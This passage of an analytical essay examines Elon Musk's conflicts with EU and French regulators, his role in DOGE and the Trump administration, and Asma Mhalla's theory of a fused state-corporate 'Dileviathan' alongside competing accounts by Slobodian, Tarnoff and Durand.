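The European Commission fined X 120 million euros on 5 December 2025. It was the first penalty under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that regulators found that X's blue checkmarks were deceptive and could expose users to scams. The Commission's notice also faulted X's archive of advertisements and its obstruction of researchers who wanted public data. None of these breaches concerns which opinions people may post, although Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*, describes the fine as a penalty for failing to fight disinformation and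 hate speech. The fine is therefore weak support for American officials' claim that the Act is censorship.

X asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. It also proposed changes to end the breaches, which the Commission accepted on 15 July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X has therefore not placed itself above EU law, since it is changing its service to comply even while it fights the case in court.

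On 24 September the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X in the case. Brett Shumate, a senior official there, said the department would not tolerate "regulatory overreach" against American companies. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws to protect its citizens. Cook and Chan note that the department had intervened for another Musk company in July, in a lawsuit over gas turbines at an xAI data centre. Mhalla's functional continuum mostly describes companies adding to the power of their state, but here the state was using its power to help a company. It is also hard to say that Musk had overturned the legal order by himself, since he was relying on one government to resist another's law.

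The French case is criminal and concerns Musk personally. Paris prosecutors began in January 2025 by looking into X's algorithm and possible fraudulent data extraction. They later added suspected complicity in distributing child sexual abuse images, sexual deepfakes made by Grok, and denial of crimes against humanity. Gendarmes searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026, the day after SpaceX announced it had bought xAI. Prosecutors invited Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to a voluntary interview on 20 April, but neither came.

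The prosecutors then passed the case to investigating judges, who have stronger powers. They asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a status that French judges give to suspects before deciding whether to send them to trial. According to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), the judges could do this by warrant if Musk, who had already ignored an invitation, failed to appear again. At the end of August Johanna Brousse, who heads the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling in a forthcoming book for the suspects to be placed under formal investigation.

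One part of it closely resembles economic trolling. In March 2026 the prosecutors told the SEC and the US Justice Department they suspected that someone had deliberately created the controversy over Grok's deepfakes to raise the value of X and xAI, as Fortune (2026) reported. SpaceX was planning to list its shares in June, and the prosecutors said that X was "clearly losing momentum", according to The Connexion's *Elon Musk criticises French officials after they share information with US counterparts*. They had looked at posts in which Musk celebrated Grok's image-making while downloads of the app rose sharply. If they are right, Musk used outrage to raise a valuation, after using doubt to lower one in 2022. But the rise in downloads shows only that the controversy attracted users, not that he planned it.

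Musk rejected the original accusations in July 2025 as a "politically motivated criminal investigation", and X said the aim was ultimately to restrict free speech. This defence is weak against the gravest allegations, because distributing child sexual abuse images is a crime whatever the publisher's politics. It is a better answer to Mhalla's own demand, because poisoning public debate is not a crime, and if it became one, the politicians Musk attacks would have an interest in how the courts defined it.

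French politicians have already moved in that direction. Oduah (2026) reports in *France accuses Elon Musk of 'online harassment' of Europe leaders* that in October 2026 the foreign minister accused Musk of "online harassment" of European leaders and warned of interference in the 2027 presidential election. In August, Marine Tondelier, the Green leader and a candidate in that election, had said that France could suspend X during election periods if it detected foreign interference. A suspension would silence every French user of X as well as Musk. Yiğit (2026) reports in *Musk’tan Fransa'daki seçimlerde yabancı müdahaleyi önlemek için X’in kapatılmasını isteyen siyasetçiye tepki* that Musk did not defend free speech in his reply but wrote that he wanted Tondelier herself shut down for betraying France.

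## The 2024 election, DOGE and the Trump administration

Before 2024, Musk dealt with the American government from outside, as a contractor or defendant. He then helped elect Donald Trump and worked for him for four months. In *Cyberpunk*, published a few months after the two fell out publicly, Mhalla argues that the American state and the largest technology companies are merging.

### From donor to adviser

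Musk spent close to 300 million dollars to help elect Trump and other Republicans in 2024, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2025). The rest of the industry was divided. EUISS (2025), the European Union's institute for security studies, charted Federal Election Commission data on technology donors who gave a million dollars or more. The investor Marc Andreessen backed Trump, while LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz backed his opponent, Kamala Harris.

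Musk also used X for the campaign. *X como megáfono neorreaccionario* (2024), an essay in *Nueva Sociedad*, describes a fawning interview with Trump on the platform and a deepfake of Harris that Musk circulated.

On his first day back in office, Trump signed an executive order turning the US Digital Service, a technology office, into the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Musk led it as a "special government employee", a temporary status, and promised to cut two trillion dollars from federal spending. According to the French institute Ifri (2025), DOGE's mission was both to cut federal jobs and to neutralise officials whom Trump's circle had seen as ideological opponents during his first term.

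In February 2025 the White House told a court that Musk could only give advice and had no authority of his own. John Yoo, a law professor who had served in George W. Bush's Justice Department, told Fortune (2025) that nobody could therefore sue Musk over DOGE, because he was "really just an extension of the president". Formally, this arrangement fits Mhalla's 2022 claim that the state has the last word. It also protected Musk, whom the public took to be in charge, from having to answer for DOGE in court.

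While he held this post, Musk campaigned for the far right in Europe. On 25 January 2025, a month before the German election, he appeared by video at an Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) event and told supporters there was "too much focus on past guilt". Days earlier, at a rally for Trump's inauguration, he had made a gesture that many people took for a fascist salute, as The Nation (2025) recounts. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, defended his interventions. Musk's position was close to the administration's, since Vice-President JD Vance met the AfD's leader in Munich three weeks later.

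He left the government on 30 May 2025, after a farewell press conference with Trump in the Oval Office.

### The two-headed state

Cyberpunk is a kind of science fiction that flourished in the 1980s, in which giant corporations and the state have fused and computer networks reach into every part of life. William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* is the best-known example. Mhalla uses the genre to describe the United States under Trump, and she calls this merged power the Dileviathan, a Leviathan with two heads. In a passage that the Leipziger Zeitung (2026) quotes from the German edition, she defines it as "the dystopian fusion of the disintegrated and reconstituted state and the mega-corporations".

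According to Pirić's review, which gives the fullest summary of the book, Mhalla traces the new regime to accelerationism, the belief that capitalism should be sped up until the existing order breaks. Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, developed it in the 1990s. On the American online right it turned into neoreaction, whose followers want small, privately owned sovereign entities to replace democratic institutions. Mhalla thinks these ideas reached Vance and the people who wrote Project 2025, a plan for Trump's second term from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. She writes that venture capitalists fund these ideas the way they fund start-ups, hoping to profit from a rupture.

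The next step is to take the state apart from inside. Mhalla sees a state that claims unlimited power over borders and enemies while it privatises and deregulates nearly everything else. The Leipziger Zeitung's reviewer, Ralf Julke, cites DOGE as a prime example and says its leaders were both hijacking and gutting the state. In Mhalla's account, a strong executive remains and governs through algorithms and surveillance.

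Mhalla calls the new regime a simulacrum of fascism rather than a return to the 1930s. She takes the term from the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard, who used it for a copy without an original. The regime's leaders borrow fascism's symbols and its rhetoric about the enemy within, but they rule through the media rather than a classical dictatorship. She still finds three real resemblances to historical fascism: the fusion of party and state, a fascination with technology that recalls the Italian Futurists, and a widespread feeling of humiliation.

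If fascism now circulates as a set of signs, what Musk meant by his gesture at the rally matters less. That makes the idea attractive, but it is hard to use because a provocation, a joke and a programme then all count as evidence of the same regime.

### What Pirić objects to

Pirić, who works at the EHESS, as Mhalla does, makes three main criticisms. Mhalla relies on Hannah Arendt's theory of totalitarianism but never clearly connects it to today's technology companies, so "totalitarianism" remains more of a metaphor than a category. She uses "postmodern fascism", "hypermodern fascism" and "neofascism" interchangeably, without a criterion for telling them apart. Because she is analysing a political order that does not exist yet, many of her conclusions are speculative.

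The most damaging criticism is Pirić's related claim that Mhalla merges neoreaction, accelerationism, neofascism and Trump's MAGA movement, although these are different currents of thought. Pirić adds that neoreaction is now largely a label people adopt in marginal online communities. The differences had practical consequences in 2025. In *What the inevitable end of the Trump-Musk partnership says…*, Anstead (2025) attributes the break between the two men partly to their differing politics, since Silicon Valley's billionaires preferred a smaller government. It is hard to explain that break with a theory that puts both men in one movement.

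Another problem is Mhalla's claim, as Pirić reports it, that the system can absorb any resistance and turn it into a product. If that were true, no successful resistance could count against the theory. Mhalla does not seem to fully believe it herself, because she ends the book by calling on readers to defend their "cognitive freedom" and names journalism, the courts and the universities as the first pillars of democracy's defence.

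Some of these criticisms can be answered. Mhalla does not present *Cyberpunk* as a formal academic study, and a polemic about a regime in formation has to be written before the regime is complete. Pirić herself credits Mhalla with identifying a real shift towards control through digital systems, and calls the book a valuable introduction. Other scholars have reached similar diagnoses. Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Technofascism*, finds "striking resemblances" between historical fascism and the forms of control and organisation that have come with digital technology. *Digital Fascism and Digital Capitalism*, a 2026 journal article, makes the more cautious claim that an authoritarian digital capitalism "can turn into" digital fascism. That wording allows for the process to stop, and it is easier to defend than Mhalla's claim that a new regime is already taking hold. However, these similar diagnoses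 do not provide the criterion that Pirić asks for.

### Has Mhalla changed her mind?

The American publicity for *Cyberpunk*, which Penguin Random House also carries, credits Mhalla with the idea of a "parallel sovereignty", which she seemed to rule out in 2022. The passages reviewers and publishers quote from the book do not support the word "parallel".

Mhalla describes state and private power as merging rather than operating in parallel. Her definition of the Dileviathan centers on "fusion". In another passage, which C.H. Beck prints in its description of the German edition, she says that a "totalitarian software", both state and private, now circulates through networks. The Leipziger Zeitung's reviewer goes further and writes that huge corporations "have simply taken over the state", whereas Mhalla's own description has no clear winner.

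Mhalla has also changed her view of the relationship between the state and BigTech. In her 2022 essay, the state was the senior partner. By 2024, in the introduction to *Technopolitique*, she was calling BigTech the "alter ego" of the BigState. She also described a symbiosis, which she defined as an organic fusion of entities that survive and evolve together, and considered it more dangerous than a mere overlap. One heading in the book refers to the fragmentation of sovereignty, although another still refers to the BigState's power to make rules. By 2025, she was describing the state itself as having "disintegrated" and then been put back together.

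Mhalla places the companies inside the system in all three texts, but she became less confident that an elected government commands it. Trump's return is the most likely reason, because in 2022 she saw the state as the body that would restrain Musk, and in 2025 it gave him a government role.

### The quarrel of June 2025

The alliance broke down within a week of Musk's departure. According to International Intrigue's *The geopolitics of the Trump-Musk split* (2025), Musk called Trump's budget bill an abomination, Trump said Musk was upset about losing electric car subsidies, and Musk then threatened to abandon contracts the government needed. Musk also appeared to call for Trump's impeachment, according to a Washington Post article that Boulkhiam (2025) reproduces in *How Donald Trump and Elon Musk Became Enemies*.

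On 5 June, Trump suggested cancelling Musk's subsidies and government contracts. Musk answered that SpaceX would begin to retire Dragon, the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts to and from the International Space Station. NASA had no other American spacecraft in regular use for the job. Musk withdrew the threat the same day. In July, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump's officials had since reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that they could not cancel most of them because the Pentagon and NASA depended on the company.

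This is a good test because each description of the relationship implies a different outcome. If SpaceX were an auxiliary, Trump should have been able to discipline Musk by threatening his income. If it were a parallel sovereign, it could have withdrawn its service and lived with the consequences. If corporations had taken over the state, they would be unlikely to have let the president push their most prominent member aside. If state and company had fused, neither should have been able to leave.

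Fusion comes closest to describing SpaceX's relationship with the state. Trump and Musk both threatened to end that relationship, and neither did. But Mhalla had already described this situation in 2022, without using a theory of totalitarianism, when she warned against a "toxic" co-dependence with a gatekeeper the state would like to get rid of.

Fusion fits Musk's political role much less well. He had been gone for a week, and his objections did not stop the budget bill, which Trump signed on 4 July. Axios' *Musk says DOGE may be here to stay* (2025) reports that his department, DOGE, was due to end on 4 July 2026 and that Musk thought it might continue until 2028. It closed in November 2025. The next month he told Katie Miller, a conservative influencer and aide of his, that DOGE had been only "somewhat successful" and that he would not do it again, according to 1News' *Musk says DOGE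 only 'somewhat successful', he wouldn't do it again* (2025). In the same interview, he said he should have "worked on my companies" instead (Barrow's *Elon Musk admits DOGE was only ‘somewhat successful’*, 2025).

Trump could therefore do without Musk but not without SpaceX. In its notice for Mhalla's November 2025 talk, *Cyberpunk. le nouveau système totalitaire*, the philosophy festival Citéphilo called the relationship between Silicon Valley's "techno-gurus" and the president an "alliance". That word describes the two men's relationship more accurately than "Dileviathan" because either ally can leave.

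### State symbiosis

The historian Quinn Slobodian and the writer Ben Tarnoff have a theory that explains this difference rather better. They study "Muskism" the way social scientists study Fordism, the system of mass production and mass consumption named after Henry Ford, and they are less interested in Musk's opinions than in how his businesses make money. In Slobodian, Tarnoff and Guida's *It's Musk's World Now* (2026), a conversation for the New York Times, Tarnoff says that Musk and most of his Silicon Valley colleagues "are not libertarians", because they want to merge with the state rather than displace it. He and Slobodian call this "state symbiosis". Mhalla called Musk's ideology partly libertarian in 2022, but in 2024 she too used the word "symbiosis".

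SpaceX carried out 95% of American orbital launches in 2025, so a government that wants to act in space usually has to buy the capacity from Musk. In Verfassungsblog's *Muskism Proposes Something More Like Social War* (2026), Slobodian and Tarnoff argue that SpaceX benefits from strong client governments as long as they exercise their strength through its products, an arrangement they call "sovereignty as a service". The state may still have the final say in law, but it cannot act on its decisions without its supplier. Tarnoff says this dependence is why Trump's threat to cancel the contracts was so hard to carry out, an explanation that would apply whether or not Trump and Musk got on.

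They are less convincing on DOGE. Slobodian says it succeeded in a hidden way, by making the government dependent on artificial intelligence for basic functions, and he points to the use of Anthropic's Claude and Palantir's Maven system in the war on Iran. But the Pentagon was buying Maven before DOGE existed. Their account of DOGE's purpose also shifts. In one answer to Verfassungsblog they treat it mainly as a way to connect government databases so that firms like Palantir could use them, and in the next they say its main agenda was to purge Washington of "wokeness". Both could be true, and the second agrees with Ifri's account. If the first is right, Musk's own verdict on DOGE matters less than it seems, because he was judging the savings, while the lasting change was in who could read the data.

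### Techno-feudalism

Writing in New Left Review the week after Trump's inauguration, the economist Cédric Durand argues in *Fragile Leviathan?* that Trump was strengthening private interests at the expense of public institutions rather than trying to concentrate authority in the state. He cites two orders from Trump's first day. One ended a requirement that developers of risky AI systems share their safety tests with the government. The other created DOGE and gave it access to all unclassified government data and the task of selecting civil servants who would loyally serve the executive.

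Durand calls the wider process "technofeudalization". He writes that capitalists ordinarily invest to lower costs or meet demand, but the technology giants invest to control more of social life, and then collect rents from people and institutions that can no longer manage without them. As public bodies lose the capacity to organise society, companies take over the task and the political power that comes with it.

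The main disagreement is over what happens to the state. Durand thinks the companies gain the power that public authority loses. Slobodian and Tarnoff think a government can become more powerful and more dependent at the same time. Mhalla's "disintegrated and reconstituted" state combines both ideas, which makes it harder to say what would count against it. If the order for the Starshield limits of October 2026 did come from the White House, the limits favour Slobodian and Tarnoff, because a feudal lord would not normally take such an order from the king. But Durand did predict that Trump would give the companies more legal protection, as the Justice Department did when it supported X against the European Commission.

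His essay also contains a prediction that Mhalla's lacks. He thought that the technology billionaires had "an extremely narrow social base" and that the speed of their project would provoke resistance from the public and from other elites, which is why he called the Leviathan in his title fragile. Slobodian similarly explains DOGE's difficulties by saying that Musk was used to an audience of fans and loyal investors and was shocked by the hostility he met outside it.

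### Reconciliation and the midterm elections

Musk and Trump reconciled, and Musk accompanied Trump on his state visit to China on 13 and 14 May 2026. The Italian jurist Cassese (2026), in *L'epoca degli imperi digitali*, calls this the most eloquent example of how private and public power are now intertwined. He adds that the phenomenon is not entirely new, which gives reason to question Mhalla's claim that the regime is new.

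Musk spent 446 million dollars on Republican candidates in the November 2026 midterms, about 50% more than in 2024, and got nothing for it, in the opinion of the technology journalist Cellan-Jones (2026) in *Tense times for Trump’s Tech poodles*. According to a Fortune headline, at least 225 million dollars went to Texas, where voters elected a governor who had promised to freeze data centre construction.

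These results fit poorly with Mhalla's argument in *Cyberpunk* that the new regime rules by controlling attention and meaning, and that whoever has the code has the power. Musk controlled the code of a major social network, owned an AI company and had more money than any other donor, but his side lost. One election cannot refute her, since voters may have been reacting to prices or to Trump, and Musk's side had won in 2024 with less money. But the loss suggests that owning a platform does not by itself give someone control over what its users think.

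The Democrats' victory also lets them investigate DOGE. Cellan-Jones expects that they may prefer calling Musk before congressional committees to impeaching Trump again. Such hearings could establish who gave DOGE's orders. The White House avoided that question in 2025 by telling a court that Musk, who led DOGE, had no authority.
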